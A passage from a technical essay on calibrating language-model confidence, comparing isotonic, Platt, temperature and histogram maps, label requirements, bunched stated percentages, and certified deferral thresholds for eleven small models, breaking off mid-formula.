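| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.867 |

The map assigns almost complete confidence to an answer with a self-check probability of 0.5, and less to one with a probability close to one. This reverses the ranking, but the ECE does not show it, because it still falls from 0.058 to 0.032, the same as with isotonic regression.

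The slope is estimated from little evidence. If accuracy on the 700 calibration problems matches the test accuracy of 94.3%, about 40 answers are wrong, and nearly all the scores are close to 1. A few unusual answers can then determine the sign of the slope. The test set appears to contain at least one such answer. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.999 in one ECE bin, probably because the self-check gave a correct answer a confidence near 0. In a calibration set, such an answer would have much lower log-odds than the others. A rising curve would give it a low probability and incur a large penalty, so the fit would shift toward a falling curve.

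Faulty problems could have the same effect. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) examined 300 problems each from SVAMP and GSM8K and removed 27 and 26, respectively, as contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise flawed. If the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer is recorded as an error in the calibration set. Keeping the slope at zero or above would have prevented the reversal in either case.

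### How many errors fifty labels contain

Ma and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set for Llama-3.1-8B's answer tokens. Fifty labels improved calibration substantially on all three problem sets. GSMHard improved with even fewer, while GSM8K and SVAMP needed more for a stable improvement. They attribute this to the scarcity of errors in a small random sample from an easy set, which makes the overconfidence hard to estimate.

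Qwen3-4B has an accuracy of 94% on GSM8K, so 50 of its answers contain 50 × 0.06 = 3 errors on average. The chance that they contain no errors is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%, and a calibration map fitted on such a sample would have nothing to correct. Llama-3.1-8B has an accuracy of 35% on GSMHard, so 50 of its answers contain 32.5 errors on average.

The hard set needs fewer labels because it has a much larger calibration error to remove. More wrong answers do not make the base rate easier to estimate, since its standard error is largest when half the answers are right. The last column below shows how many labels a map that learns only the base rate would need to bring the standard error of the base rate down to a third of the uncorrected ECE.

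| Model and problem set | Expected errors in 50 | Standard error of accuracy with 50 labels | Uncorrected ECE | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 32.5 | 0.067 | 0.622 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9 | 0.054 | 0.166 | 47 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 3 | 0.034 | 0.062 | 136 |

A developer who needs confidence within five points of accuracy would therefore need more labels on the hard set, with 91 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard compared with 23 for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. Harder problems require fewer labels only when the goal is to remove a given share of the original error.

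GSMHard is also less difficult than its accuracies suggest. *PAL* (2022), which introduced it, generated the answers by taking programs that a model had written to solve GSM8K problems, putting larger numbers into them, and running them again. Some of the results are impossible, such as the negative ages and fractional numbers of people that *MARIO* (2024) mentions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Data Ability Boundary in LLMs' Math Reasoning*, checked the first 50 GSMHard answers that their own model got wrong and found that the answer key was at fault in 25. A calibration map fitted on this set estimates the probability of matching a partly wrong key, so its outputs would be too low on problems with a correct key.

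### Choosing more wrong answers to label

Because errors are so informative, Ma and colleagues suggest oversampling wrong answers when choosing calibration examples. They did not test this, but the statistics of rare events show what it would involve.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied outcomes such as wars, which occur in a tiny fraction of cases. They show that the rare cases provide more information about the slope of a logistic curve than the common ones, and that sampling equal numbers of both is often close to the best design. For a weakly informative score, the information each label provides about the slope is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers in the sample. At 94% accuracy, this is 0.056 for a random sample, compared with 0.25 for a balanced one, so each label in the balanced sample provides more than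 four times as much information.

However, a balanced sample has the wrong base rate. If right answers enter the calibration set with probability r₁ and wrong ones with probability r₀, the odds that an answer is right are multiplied by r₁/r₀ at every score. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* shows that this shifts the intercept of a logistic curve by ln(r₁/r₀) and leaves the slope unchanged. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, a map fitted on 25 right and 25 wrong answers would return about 0.50 for every answer, with an ECE of 0.44, seven times that of the uncorrected scores. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found in simulations and a case study of ovarian cancer that balancing the data made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome without ranking patients any better.

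King and Zeng give two corrections. Let τ be the true base rate and s the share of right answers in the calibration set.

1. After an ordinary fit, subtract ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (s/(1 − s))] from the intercept. With τ = 0.94 and s = 0.5, this adds 2.75 and turns an output of 0.50 into 0.94.
2. During the fit, give each right answer a weight of τ/s and each wrong answer a weight of (1 − τ)/(1 − s). Here the weights are 1.88 and 0.12, so the 25 right answers count as 47 and the 25 wrong ones as 3.

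The weights also work for histogram binning and isotonic regression, which would then use weighted fractions. Both corrections require random selection within the right answers and within the wrong ones. Wrong answers collected from user complaints, for example, may differ from errors that nobody noticed. Artificial examples break the requirement too. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) used SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class by blending real ones, and then applied an analytic correction for the base rate. The correction raised the ECE from 0.090 to 0.096.

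Both corrections also require the base rate τ. A balanced sample contains no information about τ, so a developer would have to estimate it from a separate random sample. For the Qwen models' answer tokens, a map has little to learn beyond the base rate, so the extra precision in the slope helps little.

Finding the errors also takes a lot of labeling. At 94% accuracy, someone has to label about 417 random answers to find 25 wrong ones. Those labels already give the base rate to within about 1.2 points, and there is no reason to throw most of them away. In King and Zeng's field, lists of wars already exist, and most of the effort goes into measuring the characteristics of each pair of countries. Language model scores are easy to obtain, and most of the effort goes into labeling the answers, so sampling by outcome rarely saves work.

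Sampling by score is more practical because a developer can label extra low-confidence answers, where errors are more common, without knowing in advance which are wrong. This doesn't bias the fit if the logistic curve has the right shape, and it needs no correction for the base rate. It helps little with the Qwen answer tokens, though, because almost no answers have a low score.

### Moving a map to other problems or another model

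Ma and colleagues also fitted maps on one combination of model and problem set and applied them unchanged to another, using the answer-token scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. The table gives the ECE on the target combination.

| Fitted on | Applied to | Uncorrected | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.539 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
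| Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.244 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.051 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.624 | 0.824 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Qwen, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.113 | 0.295 |
| Qwen, GSMHard | Llama, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.095 | 0.304 |

An isotonic map fitted on easy problems reduces overconfidence on hard ones but does not eliminate it, because the map's outputs are based on the accuracies of the answers it was fitted on. The Llama map fitted on GSM8K returns about 0.76 on average for GSMHard, where the accuracy is 0.35. The uncorrected scores averaged 0.97.

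When a map is fitted on GSMHard and applied to GSM8K, its stored accuracies are too low. The Llama map returns about 0.47 on average, but 82% of the answers are right, so scores that were 17 points too high become 35 points too low. For Qwen, the isotonic map returns about 0.63 for answers that are right 94% of the time. Temperature scaling does not have this problem for Qwen, probably because the two datasets need similar temperatures, 3.90 and 4.48.

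The largest failures occur when a map fitted on Qwen is applied to Llama, and they have a different cause. Llama's answer-token scores on GSM8K average about 0.99, which is close to Qwen's scores but lower than almost all of them. The isotonic map fitted on Qwen's GSM8K answers therefore gives every Llama answer the low confidence it gives Qwen's few lowest-scoring answers. Assigning 0.20 to every Llama answer reproduces both the ECE of 0.624 and the published Brier score of 0.534.

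Temperature scaling does even worse. Its ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy, which implies that its outputs are close to zero. They can fall that low because the temperature here rescales the logits of the whole vocabulary, whereas in a yes-or-no problem it can't push a confidence below 50%. Suppose the logit of the chosen token is 25 higher than that of each of 100,000 others. Its probability is 0.999999 without correction, 0.90 at Llama's own temperature of 1.82 and 0.006 at Qwen's 3.90, where the others together have nearly all the probability.

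On GSM8K, the isotonic map and the temperature fitted on Llama have no effect when applied to Qwen. Qwen's scores fall on the top step of the isotonic map, where the output is 1, and the temperature is too low to affect Qwen's differences between logits, which are much larger than Llama's.

The improvements on GSMHard from applying one model's calibrator to the other are partly luck. Llama's isotonic map assigns nearly all Qwen answers a confidence of about 0.59, which happens to be fairly close to Qwen's accuracy of 0.70. The Qwen temperature again pushes Llama's scores close to zero. This fault causes the worst result in the table, but on GSMHard it halves the ECE because most of Llama's answers are wrong.

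Ma and colleagues didn't move the self-check curves, but the published parameters suggest when a simple adjustment might work. For Llama-3.1-8B, the slope is 0.53 on GSM8K and 0.57 on GSMHard, while the intercept drops from 0.48 to −1.74. The log-odds of accuracy drop by 2.16 between the two sets, and subtracting this from the GSM8K intercept gives −1.68. That is close to the fitted value, so an estimate of the new base rate would have been nearly enough. For Qwen3-8B, the same adjustment would lower the intercept by 1.68, but the fitted intercept drops by 2.92 and the slope rises from 0.39 to 0.52.

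## Large models that state only a few percentages

Even large models state the same few percentages repeatedly, so a calibration map gets only a handful of different inputs. Token probabilities also varied little on mathematics problems, where they were close to one for nearly every answer.

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured this for six models on 1,000 questions from MMLU, the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice set about common misconceptions. They prompted each model for an answer and then a whole number from 0 ("no confidence at all") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

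| Model | Distinct levels | Commonest value | Share of answers | Accuracy there | Share of top three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 85.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 92.1% |

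The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 permitted confidence values, and 89% to 97% of their answers stated a multiple of five. Every model was overconfident by 10 to 29 points at the value it stated most often, with accuracy averaged over the three question sets. When GPT-5.2 stated 95% confidence, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA, so a calibration map fitted on one set would be several points off on another.

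Other studies found the same bunching. Merdjanovska and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label the sentiment of 872 film reviews from the SST-2 dataset. It stated eight different confidence levels, and gave 95% for more than half of its answers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the five most common confidence values covered 96% of the answers across four classification tasks, and 90% when the model reasoned before answering. Alves and Vermeersch asked the small Gemma model to grade its own answers in a separate call, and it gave 13 distinct values across 10,705 answers.

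Bunching also makes stated confidence less sensitive to difficulty. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied three small reasoning models that stated confidence below 50% for fewer than one answer in twenty. Training one of them, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for good calibration lowered its ECE but did not improve its AUROC. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A calibration map fitted on the easier set would return nearly the same outputs on the hard one.

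Dai and Wang's ranking figures are less reliable than their counts of confidence levels. They report an average AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini. On TruthfulQA, Gemini gave 69.8% of its answers a confidence of 100%, and 75% of those were right, compared with 70% of all its answers. So 75% of the right answers and 58% of the wrong ones shared the top score. Even if Gemini had ranked all its other answers perfectly, its AUROC on TruthfulQA would be 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.58 on MMLU.

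### What 200 labels tell each map

Suppose a developer labels 200 of GPT-5.2's answers. About 84 will have a stated confidence of 95%, and about 171 will have one of the three most common values. That leaves about 29 labels for the other 18 values, or 33 if the separate figures for the three question sets are averaged. Both counts give fewer than two labels per value. With 29 labels, if the 18 values were equally common, each would have a 19% chance of not appearing, so three or four would be missing on average.

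The table below applies the maps to such data. GPT-5.2's accuracy at 95% comes from Dai and Wang, and the other counts are invented. The table includes two of the rarer values and omits the other 26 labels. Platt scaling uses log-odds, with confidence capped at 0.99.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | One bin per value | Isotonic | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | 34 | 0.773 | 0.756 | 0.766 |
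| 92% | 1 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.756 | 0.792 |
| 95% | 84 | 71 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.839 |
| 98% | 2 | 2 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.904 |
| 100% | 43 | 40 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.935 |

Histogram binning with one bin per stated percentage replaces each percentage with the accuracy of the calibration answers given at that percentage. The results are reliable for the three common percentages but unreliable for the rare ones. For example, if the only calibration answer at 92% is wrong, every future answer at 92% is assigned a probability of zero.

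Each rare value adds about as much to the lookup table's overall sampling error as a common one. A value with a share w of the answers gets only about nw of the n labels, so its squared sampling error is 1/w times as large as if it had all n. But that error affects only a share w of new answers, so w cancels out. If accuracy is similar across values, the 18 rare values cause 18/21 of the sampling error, although they have only 15% of the answers. In total, the lookup table loses about 21/200, or 0.1, of skill. Putting all the rare values into one bin reduces this loss to 4/200, or 0.02, but gives a stated 60% the same output as a stated 85%. Estimating them separately takes far more labels. A standard error of 10 points at an accuracy of 70% requires 21 labels per value, and a rare value of average frequency gets that many only after about 2,600 answers.

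Isotonic regression starts from the same lookup table and merges neighbouring values wherever accuracy falls as stated confidence rises. The wrong answer at 92% joins the 44 answers at 90%, and the two right answers at 98% join those at 100%. The output for a rare value therefore stays between the outputs for the common values on either side. At the bottom of the scale, no common value lies below the rare ones, so a few wrong answers can still give an output of zero, as in the tiny groups that Khan and Misri warn about.

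Platt scaling has only two parameters, and the three common values nearly determine them. Leaving out the three answers at 92% and 98% changes no output in the table by more than about a point. The rest of the curve is an extrapolation, including the output of 0.587 for a stated 70%, where the table has no answers. The standard error is about 15 points at 70%, compared with 3 points at 95%, and the 15-point figure holds only if the relation follows a logistic curve. A lookup table with one or two labels at 70% would have a standard error of more than 30 points there.

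Most answers from Gemini and Qwen3-30B have a stated confidence of 100%, so the choice of ceiling affects the outputs for all their other answers. Platt scaling preserves the order of the confidence levels as long as the slope is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026).

### A histogram that made calibration worse

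In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of two 3-billion-parameter models that inflate stated confidence. For comparison, they also used four calibration maps to correct the stated numbers, which ran from 0 to 99. They fitted each map on half of the answers and measured ECE on the other half. PopQA and NQOpen are sets of factual questions with free-form answers.

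| Model and question set | Labels for fitting | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | about 7,100 | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | about 1,800 | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | about 7,000 | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | about 1,800 | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 |

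Temperature scaling left Qwen2.5-3B with an ECE of about 0.3 on NQOpen because the model got only about a fifth of the questions right, and the method can lower confidence in overconfident answers only to 50%. On MMLU, where accuracy is higher, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of the four.

More strangely, histogram binning raised the ECE on MMLU from 0.176 to 0.232. Too few labels cannot be the cause, because with ten bins and 7,000 labels the typical sampling error is less than two percentage points. Wide bins cannot be the cause either, because each bin's output still equals its accuracy. A large difference in accuracy between the two halves would also have hurt Platt scaling, but its ECE on the same halves was 0.026.

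The most likely cause is how the code handles tied scores at the bin edges. Bunched percentages put several cut points on the same value and leave bins empty, as in the earlier example with 200 answers. That does little harm by itself, but calibration can get worse if the code assigns a score on an edge to one bin during fitting and to another afterwards. Suppose half of the answers have a stated confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 0.6, and the other half have a stated confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 0.8. If the code puts a score on an edge in the lower bin during fitting but looks it up in the upper bin later, it maps a stated 80% to 0.8, the accuracy of the 90% answers. A stated 90% lands in an empty bin, where the code might return the midpoint, 0.95. If it does, the ECE rises from 0.15 to 0.175, and adding more labels will not lower it.

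Isotonic regression also did worse than it should have with so many labels. Code that does not pool tied scores before fitting could explain that as well. Developers can catch both faults by applying the finished map to the calibration set, where a histogram or isotonic map must have an ECE of zero.

Platt scaling was the safest of the four maps here, but the comparison includes only ECE, which can be low even when a map gives every answer a confidence close to the base rate.

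Isotonic regression worked well on stated confidence in another paper, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), which applied it to three models on seven data sets. The paper measured calibration against a model's ability to answer a question rather than against a single response. The ECE fell in 19 of the 21 cases, including one where it fell from 0.549 to 0.021. In the two cases where it rose, the uncorrected ECE was already below 0.015.

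### Low ECE, little skill

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) do include the other two measures in their comparison in *Pinocchio*. They asked GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B to state their confidence as a percentage after each answer, and collected 1,953 answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, some with images. They chose hard benchmarks, and about 53% of the answers were right. The last row of the table shows results for their own estimator, a separate model trained to read a question and an answer and predict whether the answer is correct.

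| Score | AUROC | Brier score | Skill | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | −0.31 | 0.299 |
| With Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.07 | 0.034 |
| With isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.07 | 0.009 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.34 | 0.107 |

Both maps removed most of the overconfidence and raised the skill from well below zero to 0.07. Isotonic regression had a much lower ECE than Platt scaling, but their Brier scores were almost the same, so the choice between them hardly mattered. Pinocchio's uncorrected score had a higher ECE than either map but was far more useful, because it separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

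The ECE of 0.009 is probably too low. Hayes and colleagues fitted the maps on half of the answers, but the AUROC and its confidence interval are identical for the uncorrected and the Platt-scaled scores. This suggests that they evaluated both on all 1,953 answers, including the half used for fitting. On 977 new answers, even a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over four bins would have an ECE of about 0.025 by chance.

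Isotonic regression raised the mean AUROC by 0.034 because it pooled levels where higher stated confidence went with lower accuracy. Platt scaling could not correct these reversals. Nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3.5, whose AUROC rose from 0.569 to 0.659, while GPT-5-mini's rose by 0.002 and GPT-5.2's by 0.009.

Pooling had the opposite effect on Pinocchio's own scores, which vary continuously. With maps fitted on 100 labels for each of the same three models, isotonic regression lowered the average AUROC from 0.874 to 0.866, while Platt scaling left it unchanged. Both methods brought the average ECE to 0.064.

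### Asking for a number from 0 to 20

Since the maps can do so little with bunched percentages, a developer may want to collect a finer score. The easiest way to try this is to change the scale in the prompt. Dai and Wang tried 0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 20 and 0 to 50 alongside the usual 0 to 100, and recommend 0 to 20. The ECE was two to four points lower with that scale for all six models, and task accuracy changed by less than a point.

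A calibration map would remove that part of the ECE, so changing the scale is worthwhile only if it improves the ranking. Dai and Wang measured this with meta-d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. It converts the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold to positions on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. They divided it by a measure of performance on the task. This ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.82 on average over seven models, the original six and Llama-3-8B. For GPT-5.2 it rose by 0.03, and by the same amount when they varied the prompt's wording or the randomness of the sampling.

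There are two reasons for caution. The ranking figures come from the same experiments as the impossible AUROC, and the new scale gives GPT-5.2 hardly any additional levels. A scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, as many as there are multiples of five between 0 and 100, and GPT-5.2 already put 94% of its answers on those multiples. Any gain must come from spreading the answers more evenly over the levels. There is some sign of that on MMLU, where GPT-5.2's ECEs with equal-width and equal-mass bins differed by 0.031 on the old scale and 0.006 on the new one. But 61% of its answers on the new scale were still multiples of five, which are now only 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20.

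Merdjanovska and colleagues tried a scale from 0 to 9. Qwen3-32B used seven values on the film reviews, mostly 8 and 9, and the score was about as useful for rejecting doubtful answers as before. Unusual ranges caused problems. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of the answers fell well outside the range, and a calibration map would have needed a rule for handling them. With a range of 60 to 100, the models stayed near the top of the range, and the ratio fell for all six.

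Switching to a scale of 0 to 20 takes very little effort, but it requires a new calibration set, because answers rated 19 out of 20 may not have the same accuracy as answers rated 95%. A developer can compare the AUROC of the two scales on a few hundred labelled answers before choosing one.

### Weighting the digits by their probabilities

Merdjanovska and colleagues recover more levels from the same stated percentage. When a model writes "95", it gives probabilities to other digits too, and their method takes an average over them:

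score = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d),

where d runs from 0 to 9. Suppose the tens digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, which contributes 72 + 16 = 88. If the units digit is 5 with probability 0.7, 8 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, it adds 3.5 + 0.8 = 4.3. The score is 92.3 instead of 95.

This is an approximation because it uses the probabilities for the units digit after the 9 that the model wrote, and these might differ after an 8. The formula also cannot go above 99, so a stated 100% needs a separate rule. Qwen3-32B never stated more than 98% on the film reviews, so this limit matters little there, but it is important for a model that mostly states 100%.

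The method produced at least 630 distinct levels on each of the four tasks, compared with at most 12 for the plain percentages. The average ECE barely changed (0.234 versus 0.235), so the finer scores still need a calibration map. The average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670.

The film reviews show why having more levels is useful in practice. Suppose a company wants at least 98% accuracy on the answers it accepts. With the plain percentages, one cut-off rejects 23.6% of the answers and leaves an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next rejects 39.7% and leaves 98.7%. The first falls just short, so the company has to use the second. With the weighted digits, it reaches 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

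Most of this saving comes from having a cut-off in the right place, not from better information about which answers are wrong. The first cut-off misses the target by a single answer. The published percentages imply that 140 answers with the same stated confidence lie between the two cut-offs, and that about 133 of them are right. Rejecting a random sixth of those 140 would on average raise the accuracy of the accepted answers to 98%, with only about 26% of all answers rejected. The AUROC measures the added information more fairly because it treats ties as if a coin toss broke them, and it rose by only 0.009.

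A developer needs the token probabilities at the two digit positions, which many commercial interfaces withhold. Without them, the developer can sample the answer and percentage four times and average the percentages. In the same experiment, this gave an AUROC of 0.678 and reduced the share of the five most common values from 92% to 45%, but used four times as many tokens. *ConfTuner* (2025) computes the model's probability for every confidence value from 0 to 100 and fine-tunes the model with a version of the Brier score based on these probabilities, so it also requires access to the model's parameters.

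| Way to get a finer score | Needs token probabilities | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scale from 0 to 20 | No | A new calibration set |
| Average of four stated percentages | No | Four times as many tokens |
| Separate estimator such as Pinocchio | No | Running a second model |
| Weighted digits | Yes | No extra tokens |
| ConfTuner | Yes | Fine-tuning the model |

Of the options that work without token probabilities, only the separate estimator improved the ranking substantially. Hayes and colleagues trained theirs on 32,419 labelled answers, but it also worked on models it had not seen. Its ECE was 0.259 on answers from four unseen open models. With 100 labels from each model, Platt scaling reduced this to 0.076 and isotonic regression to 0.058.

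## Eleven small models deciding when to defer to a person

Some organisations run a small open-weight model on their own computers because their data are confidential or they have no network connection. Small models make more mistakes than large ones, so it matters more which answers a person checks. Under the simplest rule, the system gives every answer whose confidence is at or above a threshold and defers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

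In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen tested whether stated confidence is good enough for this rule. The eleven tuned models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered questions from TruthfulQA and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice grade-school science questions, and gave a whole-number confidence score with each answer. Shen fitted the maps on 200 labelled questions per task and tested them on the remaining 1,271 from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA.

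In the TruthfulQA file, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a program that always chose A would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before using the file, and that program then scored 24.8%.

The table shows the ECE for five of the 22 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Accuracy | AUROC | Uncorrected | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
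| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 0.255 | 0.516 | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.224 | 0.477 | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 0.750 | 0.554 | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 0.785 | 0.629 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 0.671 | 0.640 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |

The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tasks. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because they were right more often, which brought their accuracy closer to the confidence that all the models stated.

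The published figures do not fully support Shen's claim that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved every row and beat temperature scaling throughout. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, the uncorrected ECE was 0.023, and it rose to 0.033 with Platt scaling and 0.028 with isotonic regression. Temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 cases, and its large failures all came from models that were right less than half the time.

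### Why no temperature can repair these models

Suppose a model always states a confidence c above 50% but is right less than half the time. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of c by a positive number T.

1. Since c is above 1/2, its log-odds are positive.
2. Dividing a positive number by T leaves it positive, so every output is still above 1/2.
3. The average output is therefore above 1/2, while the accuracy is below it.
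4. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it can't be smaller than the gap between the two overall averages. It must exceed 1/2 minus the accuracy.

Raising the temperature T brings the outputs closer to 1/2 but never below it. More labels don't help, because the limit comes from the form of the map. It applies only when the temperature rescales a single stated number, not when it rescales the probabilities of all the options.

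Platt scaling avoids the limit because a negative intercept can make the log-odds negative. For Gemma3-1B on ARC, a slope of zero and an intercept of ln(0.255 / 0.745) = −1.07 would set every confidence to 0.255, the base rate.

Shen searched temperatures up to 100, and the best value was at that limit in eight cases. The abstract reports that the ECEs in these cases were within one percentage point of the predicted floor. By the published accuracies, that is true of five. Llama3.2-1B on TruthfulQA, for example, had an ECE of 0.254 against a floor of 0.252. In the other three cases, Gemma3-1B was 1.5 points above the floor on TruthfulQA and 1.7 points above it on ARC, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was 3 points above it on TruthfulQA.

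The proof gives only a lower limit, so these misses are consistent with it. Part of the excess probably comes from stopping the temperature at 100, which still turns a stated 99% into 51.1%. ECE can also exceed the gap between the averages when one bin is overconfident and another underconfident.

### Fifteen lost levels

Isotonic regression had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in 12 cases, the same ECE in three and a higher ECE in seven. Its average ECE was 0.051, compared with 0.055 for Platt scaling. With 200 labels, even the accuracy on the calibration set has a standard error of about three percentage points, so these differences are no reason to prefer either method.

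Shen chose Platt scaling because it kept all the distinct confidence levels the models used, which averaged 20.2. Isotonic regression reduced them to 5.3 on average, and in the worst cases to one. A threshold can only separate answers with different scores, so with one level the system must either answer everything or defer everything.

The invented set of 200 answers from earlier shows the effect. Suppose the company accepts a risk of up to 32%. It can answer the 120 questions with a stated confidence of 95% or 100%, because 38 of those answers are wrong, a risk of 31.7%. Isotonic regression gives the 90% and 95% groups the same confidence, so the company must answer both groups or neither. Answering both along with the 100% group would raise the risk to 32.8%, so the company can answer only the 40 questions at 100%.

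The company could recover the lost coverage by answering a random 80 of the 140 questions in the merged group. The expected risk would be 31.0%, slightly lower than with the lost threshold. Isotonic regression merges only levels that were out of order on the calibration set, so the calibration labels did not support using the lost threshold.

With so few labels, however, the order can be wrong by chance. The 200 labels are spread over twenty levels, an average of ten each, and an accuracy estimated from ten answers has a standard error of up to 16 points. Two levels whose true accuracies differ by five points will often appear in the wrong order. The formula in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (Rossellini, Barber and colleagues, 2026) gives a maximum of 31 different output values for 200 labels. That is more than the twenty levels, so the size of the calibration set did not by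 itself force the merging.

For most of these models, the lost levels can't have carried much information. The AUROC was below 0.55 in 16 of the 22 cases and below 0.5 in five, so even the full set of levels ranked the answers little better than chance. Shen doesn't report the AUROC after isotonic regression, which would show directly whether merging hurt or helped on new questions.

The confidence levels matter more for a model such as Qwen2.5-14B, which has an AUROC of 0.629 on TruthfulQA. In one of Shen's examples, Platt scaling mapped the model's stated confidence of 100% to 0.94 and 90% to 0.696, just below the threshold of 0.702. The system therefore deferred the answer given at 90%, and that answer was wrong. If the map had merged the two levels, the system could not have deferred one answer while accepting the other.

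A developer can apply the deferral threshold to the raw confidence and use isotonic regression for the probability that the user sees. Platt scaling is unnecessary for the threshold because it leaves the ranking unchanged when its slope is positive.

### A certificate from 200 answers

A threshold that kept the risk below 20% on the calibration set may do worse on new questions. To allow for this, Shen uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper limit on the true error rate. If k of the n answers above a threshold are wrong, the limit is the error rate u at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of only δ:

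P(at most k errors in n answers | error rate u) = δ.

The true error rate exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. The method comes from research on image classification, including the paper *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). *COIN* (2025) applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to question answering.

Shen sets δ to 0.05, but a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best is more likely to be misled by a bound that fails. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds corrects for this, as in the guarantee for histogram bins. With 20 thresholds, each bound uses 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, and all 20 hold at once with a probability of at least 95%. The developer can then pick any threshold whose bound is within the budget.

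Suppose a threshold keeps all 200 answers and the risk budget is 20%. A model with a true error rate of 20% would make 24 or fewer errors with a probability of 0.0020, and 25 or fewer with a probability of 0.0036. The threshold therefore passes with 24 errors and fails with 25, so the observed error rate has to be 12% or lower. Smaller groups have to do better still:

| Answers above the threshold | Most errors allowed, 20% budget | Most errors allowed, 10% budget |
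|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | cannot pass |
| 100 | 9 | 2 |
| 200 | 24 | 8 |

Three of the 22 combinations passed at 20%. Qwen2.5-14B on ARC could answer 99.8% of the test questions, with a risk of 8.1%. Qwen2.5-7B on ARC could answer 93.3%, with a risk of 10.8%, and Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA could answer 43.6%, with a risk of 14.2%.

Most of the others had no chance. In 19 of the 22 cases, more than 20% of all the answers were wrong, so the system had to pick out a better group. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share that any rule must defer. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and the budget is α, the share is at least

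(μ − α) / (1 − α),

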